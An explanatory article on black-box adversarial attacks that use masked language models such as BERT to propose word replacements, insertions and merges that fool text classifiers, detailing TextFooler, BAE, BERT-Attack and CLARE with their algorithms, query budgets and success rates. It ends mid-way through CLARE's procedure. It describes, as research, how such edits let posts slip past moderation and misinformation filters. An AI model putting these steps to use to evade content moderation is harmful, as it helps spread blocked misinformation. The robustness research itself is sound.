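# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers that use masked language models to propose replacement words and spans

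## Text classifiers, black-box attackers and masked language models

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, news items by topic, or social media posts into credible and not credible. A word-level adversarial attack changes a few words of a text so that the classifier gets the class wrong while a human reader would still choose the original class. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software library for such attacks, gives an example in which replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor" changes a sentiment classifier's output from 99% positive to 100% negative.

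Early word-level attacks took replacement words from thesauri and other fixed sources of synonyms. In 2020, three attacks, BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE, instead took them from a masked language model, a neural network trained to guess hidden words from the text on both sides. From 2021, other attacks replaced a span of one or more consecutive words as a single edit.

These attacks are a practical concern for content moderation. Large platforms run classifiers on users' posts, either to pre-sort them for human reviewers or to act on them automatically, and the author of a blocked post has good reason to reword it and try again. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) imagine a filter that blocks a false headline about radioactive dust "approaching" after a fire, but might let it through if "approaching" were changed to "coming".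 In one real case from their experiments, a classifier labelled a sentence opening "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. After 26 trial rewordings, the attack replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the classifier switched to "not propaganda" with 54.65% certainty.

Larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool in those experiments. A small recurrent network was the easiest to fool, but on fact-checking the best attack scored 27% higher against a model with 7 billion parameters than against the much smaller BERT. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) drew candidates from a masked language model and tested five misinformation tasks against three classifiers. In 13 of the 15 combinations, the attack changed the decision on at least 97% of texts. A successful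 attack must also preserve meaning, but human judges found that only 7% of the edited texts in a sample, all from fact-checking, did so.

### The threat model

Call the classifier under attack the victim model, *f*. It receives a text *x* whose correct label is *y*, and it starts out right: *f*(*x*) = *y*. An adversarial example is an edited text *x′* that meets three conditions:

1. *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, so the victim now gives a wrong class.
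2. sim(*x*, *x′*) ≥ ε, so some numerical measure of similarity between the two texts stays above a threshold ε.
3. A human reader would still label *x′* as *y*.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set the problem out in nearly this form in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, which introduced CLARE. A program can check the first two conditions but not the third, so the second has to serve as a proxy for the third. But if an attack on a fact-checking model swaps a name or a number in the claim, the similarity score may barely move even though the claim's meaning has changed. The victim's new answer may then be correct, in which case the attack has achieved nothing. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion found such edits among the highest-scoring examples in their tests.

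An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Someone spreading false news wants the classifier to accept false items as credible and gains nothing from having credible items labelled false. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, found it easy to make a classifier call a real article fake and much harder to make it call a fake one real. Averaging over both directions would therefore overstate how vulnerable that classifier is to such an attacker. For propaganda and rumours, however, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion found the attacker's preferred direction easier.

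Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack the attacker has the victim's internal weights and can compute directly which words matter most. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) distinguishes three levels of black-box feedback: none at all, the chosen class alone, and a probability for every class. Access to the chosen class alone is called hard-label, and access to the probabilities soft-label. (Some authors call soft-label access "grey-box".)

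Soft labels give an attacker much more information than hard labels. Suppose the victim gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, and changing one word lowers this to 0.80. A soft-label attacker learns that the edit helped and keeps it. A hard-label attacker sees the same label before and after, and learns almost nothing. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) therefore starts by replacing words with random synonyms, up to 30% of the text, until the label flips. It then restores original words wherever the label stays wrong, and finally runs a genetic algorithm (repeated recombination and selection of variants) to bring the text as close to the original as it can. Maheshwary et al. consider soft-label access unrealistic because a deployed system need not publish its probabilities, but BAE, BERT-Attack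 and CLARE all rely on it.

Each request to the victim for a prediction is a query, and attacks in experiments can also use far more queries than a real platform would allow. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) estimates that social media platforms allow a user between 10 and 100 posts a day, though the platforms do not disclose their limits. The attack of Jin and colleagues needed an average of 4,403 queries per article against a BERT fake news classifier, which would take about 44 days at 100 posts a day. An attacker who knows what data the victim was trained on can get around the limit by training a substitute and querying that instead, provided that the resulting texts also fool the real system.

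### The four parts of a word-level attack

Morris and colleagues treat every attack as a search problem and build it from a goal function (has the attack succeeded?), a transformation that generates edits, constraints that rule some edits out, and a search method. For attacks on classifiers the goal hardly varies, while the ranking of words, which they count as part of the search, deserves separate attention. A word-level attack then has these four parts:

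1. It finds the vulnerable positions, the words on which the victim's decision most depends.
2. It proposes candidates for each position, that is, possible replacements or insertions.
3. It filters out candidates that would spoil the grammar or the meaning.
4. It searches over combinations of the surviving edits until the label changes or the options run out.

The last part is necessary because there are too many possible versions to test them all. A 20-word review with 50 candidate replacements for each word has 51^20 possible versions, or about 10^34.

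TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues published in 2019, shows the parts at work and became the usual point of comparison for the attacks that followed. It assumes soft-label access. To find the vulnerable positions, it deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. Writing *p*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the victim gives to class *y*, the importance of word *w* is

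*I*(*w*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without *w*).

If deleting a word changes the predicted class, TextFooler adds the rise in the new class's probability to the word's score. For example, a classifier might give "The food was good" a probability of 0.96 for "positive". If deleting "good" lowers this to 0.55 and deleting "food" lowers it to 0.95, the importances are 0.41 and 0.01, and the attack starts with "good". It skips stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would make the sentence ungrammatical. Ranking the words makes the attack much more effective. On AG News, a collection of short news items in four topics, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 80.8%.

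Candidates come from a word embedding, a table that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers so that related words lie close together. Ordinary embeddings also place opposites such as "fast" and "slow" near each other, because they appear in similar sentences. TextFooler uses a "counter-fitted" embedding, adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It takes the 50 nearest words, excluding any whose cosine similarity to the original word is below 0.7.

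The candidates then go through two filters. The first keeps only those with the same part of speech as the original word. The second puts each candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the source text, using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a neural network that turns a whole text into one vector. It removes candidates whose similarity score is below the threshold ε.

TextFooler's search is greedy. If any surviving candidate flips the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct class and moves to the next word in the ranking. It never revises a choice, which uses fewer queries but can leave unnecessary changes in the text. For this reason, Fazla and colleagues use beam search, which keeps several partly edited versions at once and discards the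 weakest at each step.

The weak point is the second part. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, print what TextFooler made of the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises":

> This flick citations disparate revel and surprises.

The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, but the altered sentence does not read like something a person wrote. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, trace the problem to the embedding, which has a single point for each word, even if the word has several senses. The neighbours of "poor" therefore include words for having no money. In "The restaurant service was poor", an example from Garg and Ramakrishnan, "poor" may be replaced with "broke" when the sentence needs a word like "terrible". Counter-fitting does not help here, since "broke" is a synonym of "poor"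 in other sentences. Jin and colleagues report the same fault in their own output, where "testify" replaces "shows" in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another.

Filters evidently miss some of these errors, and they can only remove candidates. If none of the 50 nearest words suits the sentence, a stricter filter leaves the attack with no candidates. BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE address this by generating candidates based on the sentence.

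### What a masked language model returns

The best-known masked language model is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it on English Wikipedia and a corpus of books, which together contain about 3.3 billion words. BERT processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several tokens called subwords, each covering part of the word.

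Training needs no labels. The procedure picks 15% of the token positions at random and trains the model to predict the original tokens there. It replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask every chosen token because the mask symbol never occurs in the tasks people later use the model for, and a model that had learned to predict only at masks would be poorly prepared for them. The mixture also lets BERT make a prediction at a position where a word is still visible.

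At each chosen position, the model outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the original token, so training adjusts the weights to make that token more likely in its context. The model uses the words on both sides of the gap. In "The food was ____ but the staff were rude", the words after the gap suggest that the missing word is praise, and a model that reads only from left to right would have to fill the gap without them.

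For "The food was ____", the output might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| good | 0.21 |
| great | 0.14 |
| delicious | 0.11 |
| excellent | 0.08 |
| bad | 0.05 |
| cold | 0.04 |
| terrible | 0.02 |
| all other tokens | 0.35 |

An attacker who wants to replace "good" in "The food was good" can take candidates from the model's list. These are all grammatical and are all things people say about food, which candidates from the embedding table might not be, but they include "bad" and "terrible". The probabilities measure how well a token fits the visible text, and once "good" is masked, that text no longer shows that the reviewer liked the meal. A masked language model therefore provides fluent replacements, but the attack needs another way to preserve the meaning. Each mask also stands for exactly one token, so a single mask cannot be filled with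 a longer phrase.

BERT can also be the classifier under attack. To turn it into a classifier, Devlin and colleagues add a single output layer, which converts the vector at a special first position into one score per class, and then continue training all the weights on labelled texts. This step, called fine-tuning, took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors for any task in their paper. Many experiments on these attacks therefore use BERT twice, in its original form to propose words and fine-tuned as the classifier to fool.

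### How researchers score an attack

The main measure is the attack success rate: of the texts that the victim classified correctly, the share for which the attack finds a misclassified version within its constraints. Papers often print accuracy before and after the attack instead, and the conversion is simple. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, tested 1,000 AG News items, on which accuracy fell from 94.2% to 10.6%. The victim had 942 items right at the start and 106 at the end, so the attack broke 836 of them:

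(94.2 − 10.6) / 94.2 = 83.6 / 94.2 = 88.7%.

Subtracting the final accuracy from 100 would give 89.4%, but that figure wrongly includes the 58 items that the victim misclassified before the attack. Counting only items that the victim originally classified correctly, TextFooler's drop to 12.5% is a success rate of 86.7%.

TextFooler and the newer BERT-Attack had similar success rates on AG News, but BERT-Attack changed fewer words and made fewer queries. Its perturbation rate, the share of a text's words that the attack changed, was 15.4%, compared with 22.0% for TextFooler. In an item of average length (43 words), that is between six and seven words compared with roughly nine. BERT-Attack made 213 queries per text, and TextFooler made 357.

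Perplexity stands in for fluency. A language model, usually the small version of GPT-2, reads the text from left to right and assigns a probability to each of its *N* tokens given the ones before. Perplexity is

exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token | preceding tokens) ).

If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text a higher probability, which researchers take as a sign of fluency. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the CLARE paper reports a perplexity of 51.5 for the original texts and 163.3 for TextFooler's versions, so sentences like the one about the flick do raise perplexity.

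Most papers measure closeness of meaning with USE similarity. The encoder turns the two texts into vectors *u* and *v*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Researchers disagree about how well the score tracks human judgements of meaning. Papers often use it both to filter texts during the attack and to evaluate the finished text. If the attack discards everything below a threshold, the reported average will naturally be high.

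Perturbation rate, perplexity and similarity are normally averaged over successful attacks only. An attack that succeeds only on the easiest texts can score well on all three, because the averages exclude the difficult texts, which would have needed more changes. The success rate depends on ε and the other constraints, because a looser threshold admits more candidates and the attack then succeeds on more texts. Success rates are comparable only between attacks run under the same constraints.

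## How a masked language model proposes a replacement word

An attacker can get replacement words from BERT in two ways. BAE replaces the original word with a mask token and uses BERT's predictions for that position. BERT-Attack leaves the word in the text and uses BERT's predictions at its position. The choice affects how closely the candidates follow the original meaning and how often BERT has to run.

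### BAE-R: masking one word at a time

BAE has four modes, three of which insert words. The mode that only replaces them, BAE-R, keeps most of TextFooler's structure and changes the source of the candidates. Garg and Ramakrishnan set out the procedure as follows:

1. Rank the words by deleting each in turn, as TextFooler does.
2. Take the highest-ranked word not yet tried, put a mask in its place, and run BERT on the result.
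3. Keep the *K* = 50 most probable tokens for the gap.
4. Discard stop words, tokens with a different part of speech from the original word, and tokens that bring the text's USE similarity to the source below 0.8. For sentiment tasks, discard antonyms too.
5. Choose among the remaining tokens by TextFooler's greedy rule. If none of them changes the label, keep the one that most lowers the probability of the correct class and go back to step 2.

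The attack fails if it runs out of words.

Step 2 masks a word in the partly edited text, so each new candidate has to fit the replacements already made. TextFooler turned the film sentence into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE-R turned it into "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". BAE-R's version also changed the classifier's answer to negative, but it is ordinary English. In a restaurant review, BAE-R replaced "great" with "decent" and "perfect" with "outstanding". "Decent" fits the sentence, though it is much weaker praise.

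BERT proposes "bad" for a masked "good" because its training doesn't favour synonyms over opposites. The rest of the text sometimes makes "bad" improbable, as when the review continues "and we will definitely be back".

When no candidate changes the label, BAE-R keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct class. On a sentiment task, that is often a word that actually changes the sentiment, so BAE-R is likely to choose an antonym if the filters miss it. The antonym filter covers only sentiment tasks. On news or fact-checking tasks, "rose" can still become "fell" if the similarity score stays above 0.8.

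### Earlier attacks with language models

Garg and Ramakrishnan were not the first to use a language model to generate adversarial examples, though they write that, to the best of their knowledge, they were. Alzantot and colleagues used one in a 2018 attack to filter out implausible sentences. In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used language models to propose the words themselves.

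Their attack combines a model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left. For a gap at position *m*, each word *w* gets the score

*S*(*w*) = *p*forward(*w* | words before *m*) × *p*backward(*w* | words after *m*),

and the 30 words with the highest scores become the candidates. The attack then changes the text in random steps, using Metropolis-Hastings sampling. This method accepts or rejects each step so that the search favours texts that are probable under a language model and likely to receive a wrong label.

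A masked language model has an advantage over this score because it uses both sides of the gap together. The product of two separate probabilities can favour a word that suits each half of the sentence but not the whole. Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that Shi and Huang had already used masked prediction to test models that detect paraphrases. BAE and BERT-Attack, at about the same time, turned it into a general method of attacking text classifiers.

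The older attack could also change a text's meaning. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the classifier had to determine whether a statement followed from a description of a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth. The attack changed "near his mouth" in the statement to "near his car". The classifier's answer changed from "entailment" to "neutral", which was correct for the altered statement.

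### BERT-Attack: leaving the word visible

BERT-Attack, the attack of Li and colleagues, also works through the words in order of importance, but it runs BERT before it makes any edits:

1. Replace each word in turn with a mask and rank the words by how far the victim's raw score for the correct class falls. Keep only a fixed share of the words at the top.
2. Run BERT once on the whole original text, with nothing masked, and store the *K* most probable tokens at every position.
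3. Take the next word in the ranking and look up its stored candidates. Remove stop words and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms.
4. Put the candidates into the text one at a time and query the victim. Stop as soon as one changes the label.
5. If none does, keep the candidate that most lowers the score of the correct class, and go back to step 3.

A word that BERT splits into subwords needs an extra step, which combines the predictions for its parts.

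The stop-word filter is needed because common function words fit many positions but carry little content. For example, "It was good" could become "It was over". The antonym filter is needed because leaving the original word visible makes opposites less likely but does not rule them out. Li and colleagues concede that antonyms and unrelated words still sometimes get through.

"BERT-ATTACK: Adversarial Attack Against BERT Using BERT" illustrates its main difference from BAE with the sentence "I like the cat." BAE masks "cat", so BERT sees only "I like the ____." and "dog", "idea" and "music" fit as well as "cat". BERT-Attack leaves "cat" in place, so the predictions at that position also depend on it. "Cat" itself ranks first, and the tokens below it are more likely to be related words such as "cats" or "kitten".

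Leaving the word visible also saves time. BAE-R must run BERT again for every word it tries to replace, while BERT-Attack gets candidates for all positions from a single run. BERT-Attack also uses no sentence encoder during the search. On IMDB film reviews, it took 16.0 seconds per text, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler. But the stored candidates don't reflect earlier edits. If the attack has already changed "cat" to "dog", its candidates for "miaowed" later in the text still suit a cat.

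Li and colleagues justify not masking the word by citing *BERT-based Lexical Substitution* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2019), a paper about replacing a word without changing the meaning of its sentence. However, that paper recommends neither masking the word nor leaving it visible. If the word is visible, the model gives it about 99.99% of the probability, and Zhou and colleagues consider it unreliable to choose alternatives from the remaining 0.01%.

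This concentration follows from BERT's training. At some of the positions BERT has to predict, a token is still visible, and it is the original half the time and a random one the other half. Random tokens rarely fit their sentences, so a visible token that does fit is almost certainly the original.

Zhou and colleagues instead hide part of the word by setting 30% of the numbers in its input vector to zero. The table below shows BERT's suggestions for "strong" in a sentence about a gift of wine that is "too strong to drink". The last column, from Zhou and colleagues' supplementary notes, gives the share of cases in a 2007 benchmark where BERT's top 50 suggestions included at least one substitute that human annotators had proposed.

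| Original word | Suggestions for "strong" | Valid substitute in top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | hot, thick, sweet, much | 79.5% |
| Visible | stronger, strongly, hard, much | 90.3% |
| Partly hidden | tough, powerful, potent, hard | 94.2% |

These figures support BERT-Attack's choice over BAE's, since keeping the word visible put a valid substitute in the list in about 11% more of the cases. But on the same benchmark, BERT's first suggestion was valid in only 9.2% of cases with the word visible and 5.7% with it hidden. An attack can try the whole list, so it does not need the first suggestion to be good. However, it chooses from the list by the effect on the victim model, and a valid synonym may have less effect than a poor one.

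### BERT-Attack compared with TextFooler

Li and colleagues tested both attacks on fine-tuned BERT classifiers, with 1,000 texts from each dataset:

| Dataset (average length) | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (157 words) | BERT-Attack | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 | 0.77 |
| | TextFooler | 95.6% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 | 0.74 |
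| IMDB (215 words) | BERT-Attack | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 0.86 |
| | TextFooler | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 0.86 |
| AG News (43 words) | BERT-Attack | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 | 0.63 |
| | TextFooler | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 | 0.57 |

On the longer reviews, as on AG News, BERT-Attack succeeded about as often as TextFooler but changed fewer words. On Yelp, BERT-Attack's success rate was 94.7% and TextFooler's was 93.1%, but in a review of average length BERT-Attack changed about six words and TextFooler about 20. BERT-Attack also made only 37% as many queries as TextFooler.

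Changing fewer words does not guarantee that the meaning is better preserved. BERT-Attack's candidates need not be synonyms, so a single replacement can change the meaning more than a TextFooler replacement would. On IMDB, BERT-Attack changed fewer words than TextFooler but had the same similarity score. Li and colleagues' examples vary in quality. Replacing "story" with "plot" in a hostile review of a television adaptation changed the label to positive, and few readers would notice the edit. In a favourable review, "highly recommend" became "inordinately recommend", which is odd English.

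Increasing the number of candidates, *K*, raised the success rate and lowered USE similarity by less than 2%. Li and colleagues also tried dropping candidates that BERT gave a low probability. On IMDB this reduced the queries per text from 454 to 440, but the classifier's accuracy after the attack rose from 11.4% to 12.4%, so a few successful attacks had depended on improbable words.

The CLARE paper, by a different team, repeated the comparison with the same USE filter for every attack. The team kept the punctuation in the texts because they had found that removing it made the victim easier to fool. TextFooler now succeeded more often on Yelp (77.0% against 71.8%), and BERT-Attack more often on AG News (63.4% against 56.1%). BERT-Attack still changed fewer words, 10.7% against 16.6% on Yelp and 7.9% against 23.3% on AG News. Its texts were also more fluent, with a perplexity on AG News of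 90.6 compared with 331.3 for TextFooler. BERT-Attack therefore kept its advantage in edits and fluency, but its advantage in success rate depended on the setup.

The same experiments show why it helps to generate candidates with a language model rather than only filter them with one. The team built a version of TextFooler that kept only the 20% of its candidates that GPT-2 rated most fluent. On Yelp, this cut perplexity from 163.3 to 90.0, about the same as BERT-Attack's 90.8. But the success rate fell from 77.0% to 34.0%, because most of the embedding's candidates did not suit the sentence and few remained after filtering.

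### BERT as both proposer and victim

BAE-R did less well against BERT than against older classifiers. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested it on seven datasets and three victims. Against a convolutional network it beat TextFooler on all seven, and against a recurrent network on six. Against BERT it won on only one, TREC, a set of questions sorted by type. The table gives the BERT classifier's accuracy after each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

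| Dataset | Test texts | TextFooler | BAE-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 30.0% | 36.0% |
| Yelp | 100 | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| IMDB | 100 | 32.0% | 46.0% |
| MR (film reviews) | 1,067 | 30.7% | 44.1% |
| MPQA (opinions) | 1,060 | 36.2% | 43.9% |
| Subj (subjectivity) | 1,000 | 69.5% | 77.2% |
| TREC | 500 | 42.8% | 37.2% |

The differences are only six sentences on Amazon and four on Yelp, so they mean little. On MR, however, the classifier still labeled about 140 more reviews correctly under BAE-R than under TextFooler.

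Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute this to the fact that the proposer, the model that supplies the candidates, has the same weights that the BERT classifier had before fine-tuning. Tokens that the proposer scores as likely in a sentence may therefore barely change the classifier's internal representation of it. The CLARE paper similarly conjectures that attacking a model with its own information is less efficient.

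Li and colleagues tested this in the CLARE paper by running their attack with three proposers on the same BERT classifier for AG News. Two were the standard RoBERTa model and a smaller, distilled copy of it. RoBERTa is a later masked language model with BERT's design, trained on much more text.

| Proposer | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.4% | 8.3% | 95.2 | 0.71 |
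| RoBERTa | 79.3% | 6.3% | 88.9 | 0.75 |
| Distilled RoBERTa | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.76 |

The success rates differ by less than one percentage point, far too little to explain BAE-R's deficit. The attack needed more edits with BERT than with RoBERTa, which fits the conjecture. But RoBERTa may be the better language model, in which case it would need fewer edits against any victim. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that also varies the victim.

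Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, tested two attacks on both BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. The attacks are white-box because they use the victim's internal gradients to rank words. They rank words and filter candidates in the same way, but one takes its candidates from a counter-fitted embedding and the other takes them from BERT. On IMDB, the embedding's candidates succeeded more often against BERT (42.9%) than against RoBERTa (34.3%), while BERT's candidates succeeded more often against RoBERTa (81.5%) than against BERT (76.6%). The same reversal appeared on all four of their datasets, as the conjecture predicts.

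Yoo and Qi instead suspect that many of BERT's candidates change the text's correct label. RoBERTa is the better classifier, so it more often gives such a text its new, correct label, and the experiment then counts a correct answer as a successful attack. If they are right, some of the gap between 42.9% and 76.6% also comes from these false successes.

Their other results suggest that shared weights do not explain BAE's weakness. If they did, BAE should catch up with TextFooler when the victim is RoBERTa, but it did not. TextFooler's success rate was 18 to 39 percentage points higher than BAE's against BERT, and 21 to 38 points higher against RoBERTa.

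In *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2024) used AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, to propose replacement words. They attacked a fine-tuned AraBERT classifier, a recurrent network and a convolutional network. The attack succeeded on 51%, 51% and 50% of hotel reviews, respectively, and on 26%, 25% and 30% of social media posts.

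A shared origin may make an attack need a few extra edits, but there is little evidence that it greatly reduces the success rate. Masked-model candidates succeeded more often than embedding candidates when Yoo and Qi held everything else constant, so they are not weak in general. BAE-R's weaker results more likely come from other differences between the two attacks, such as how strictly they filter.

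### Training the proposer for the task

BAE and BERT-Attack use BERT without further training. Later work trains BERT further so that it proposes better candidates. *Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) addresses two faults in the earlier attacks. BERT-Attack had changed "top" to "bottom" in a film review, which reversed the meaning. BAE had changed "the performances are immaculate" to "the finances are immaculate", which is grammatical but has nothing to do with films.

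To address reversed meanings, they used contrastive learning, which trains a model to place some texts close together and others far apart. They made two altered copies of each training sentence, changing about 20% of the content words. One copy contains synonyms and other closely related words from WordNet, a lexical database, and the other contains antonyms. Let *h* be BERT's vector for the original sentence, *h*⁺ its vector for the synonym copy and *h*⁻ its vector for the antonym copy. The loss for one sentence is

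−log [ exp(*f*(*h*, *h*⁺)/τ) / Σ*ⱼ* ( exp(*f*(*h*, *hⱼ*⁺)/τ) + exp(*f*(*h*, *hⱼ*⁻)/τ) ) ],

where *f* is cosine similarity, τ is a constant set to 0.05, and the sum runs over all sentences *j* in the training batch. The loss is low when the original lies close to its own synonym copy and far from the antonym copies.

The attackers also continued BERT's ordinary masked training on texts like those the victim classifier handles, to keep candidate replacements on topic. To attack a classifier of short film reviews, they used reviews from IMDB. They avoided the victim's own training set because candidates that resemble it are less likely to cause errors.

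Minimising both losses at once made the candidates too uniform, so the researchers alternated between them. They measured the effect on the MR film reviews with BERT as the victim and a limit of 75 queries per text:

| Proposer | Success rate | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT as released | 56.4% | 0.654 |
| With film-review training | 56.7% | 0.688 |
| With both losses at once | 60.6% | 0.848 |
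| With alternating losses | 65.4% | 0.792 |

The semantic score combines edit distance with the similarity of sentence embeddings. Training on film reviews alone hardly changed the success rate, so the gain came from adding the contrastive loss and from alternating. TextFooler had a success rate of 63.4% under the same query limit. The extra training moved the masked-model attack from seven points below that rate to two points above it.

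Some candidates still change the meaning or break the grammar. For "performances", the trained model's list includes "characters", "actors", "effects" and "scenes". These all fit a film review, but none means the same as "performances". The paper's improved example reads "the script are immaculate", which is ungrammatical and praises the writing instead of the acting.

In *Semantically Improved Adversarial Attack Based on Masked Language Model via Context Preservation*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that strict constraints on meaning filter out so many candidates that the success rate falls. Their method, SAM-CP, first uses linguistic constraints to select good replacements automatically, then fine-tunes the masked language model to predict them. More of the model's candidates should then satisfy the constraints without a filter. The researchers report that this made the edited texts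 significantly closer in meaning to the originals on three datasets, with several masked language models.

### Masked-model candidates in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks often use a masked language model as a ready-made part of a larger system. Fazla and colleagues pass its most probable suggestions to their beam search, which can also keep the original word or delete it. Deletion helps with difficult texts but can introduce grammatical errors. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) aims to make people stop trusting an attack detector. It uses BERT's suggestions to add words that set off the detector while the classifier's answer stays correct.

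The method has also been used beyond English and classifiers. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla, masks a word, fills the gap and compares the sentiment model's output before and after. One replacement changed the subject of the sentence and raised the model's confidence in "positive" by 33.89 percentage points, although the predicted label stayed correct. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applies such replacements to search systems, the reward models that score answers during training, and generative language models. The attacks succeeded, and their texts were much more readable than those produced by choosing replacements with the attacked model's gradients.

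The main criticisms are about whether the replacements preserve meaning and whether they suit the classifier under attack. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) criticises attacks such as BERT-Attack for taking candidates from an outside source that isn't optimised for the target classifier. BERT produces the same list for a given sentence whichever classifier is under attack, and only the later search adapts to that classifier.

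Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *HQA-VLAttack* that context alone cannot preserve meaning, because both "love" and "hate" fit the gap in "I ____ you". This objection applies more to BAE, which masks the original word, than to BERT-Attack, which leaves it visible. Their attack targets models that match images with captions. It first looks for synonyms in a counter-fitted embedding, and uses BERT-Attack's method only when the embedding has no entry for the word.

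A masked language model can propose replacements for words that are missing from a word embedding. In an example from the CLARE paper, a news item reports the resignation of the US government's "cybersecurity chief". TextFooler could not replace "cybersecurity" because its embedding did not include the word, but the masked language model proposed "security", "surveillance", "cryptography", "intelligence" and "encryption".

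## Inserting, merging and ordering edits

BERT-Attack and BAE-R replace words one for one, so the edited text has as many words as the original. CLARE can also insert a word or merge two words into one. BERT-Attack and BAE rank the words before looking for replacements, while CLARE tries out edits at every position and ranks the edits.

### CLARE's three actions

Every CLARE action puts one mask into the text and fills it with one token from a masked language model. Replace masks the token at position *i*. Insert adds a mask after that token, which makes the text one token longer. Merge puts a single mask in place of the tokens at *i* and *i* + 1, which makes the text one token shorter.

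Li and colleagues illustrate all three with the news item about the government's "cybersecurity chief", taking "cybersecurity" as the token at position *i*:

| Action | Masked text | In the example | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁ ____ *x*ᵢ₊₁ … *x*ₙ | the government's ____ chief | security, surveillance, cryptography, intelligence, encryption |
| Insert | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ ____ *x*ᵢ₊₁ … *x*ₙ | the government's cybersecurity ____ chief | technology, defense, intelligence, program, project |
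| Merge | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁ ____ *x*ᵢ₊₂ … *x*ₙ | the government's ____ | chief, consultant, administrator, scientist, secretary |

Merge can fill the gap with one of the two words it masked. Choosing "chief", for example, only deletes "cybersecurity". The other candidates drop both words, and "secretary" changes the meaning, because "the government's secretary" is a different official.

Li and colleagues say that the three actions together can, in principle, turn any text into any other. In practice, they allow Merge only on noun phrases because this made the output more grammatical. They find these phrases with a standard language-processing toolkit. CLARE can therefore merge "cybersecurity chief" but not "abruptly resigned", which follows it in the same item.

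### Choosing a word for the mask

Write *x̃* for the masked text and *x̃*(*z*) for the same text with token *z* in the gap. CLARE's candidate set is

*Z* = { *z* ∈ *V* : *p*MLM(*z* | *x̃*) > *k* and sim(*x*, *x̃*(*z*)) > ℓ },

where *V* is the masked language model's vocabulary. The condition on *p*MLM keeps tokens that fit the surrounding text. The condition on similarity keeps tokens that leave the text close to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder on a window of 15 words around the edit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*, give the thresholds as *k* = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7.

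With CLARE's probability threshold of 0.005, the number of candidate tokens depends on the sentence. Probabilities sum to one, so fewer than 200 tokens can pass. Where the context almost determines the missing word, only a few do, but BAE would still take its fixed 50, including some that hardly fit. If no token meets both conditions, CLARE drops the action.

Like BAE, CLARE hides the original word, so opposites can still pass both conditions.

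From the candidate set, CLARE takes the token that most lowers the victim's probability for the true label:

*z* = arg min over *z′* ∈ *Z* of *p*f(*y* | *x̃*(*z′*)).

This step costs one query for every candidate.

### From scored actions to an edited text

The full attack runs as follows:

1. At each position of the original text, find the best token for Replace, for Insert and for Merge. A text of *n* tokens gives up to 3*n* actions.
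2. Give each action *a* the score −*p*f(*y* | *a*(*x*)), where *a*(*x*) is the original text with only that action applied.
3. At each position, keep the action with the highest score and discard the others.
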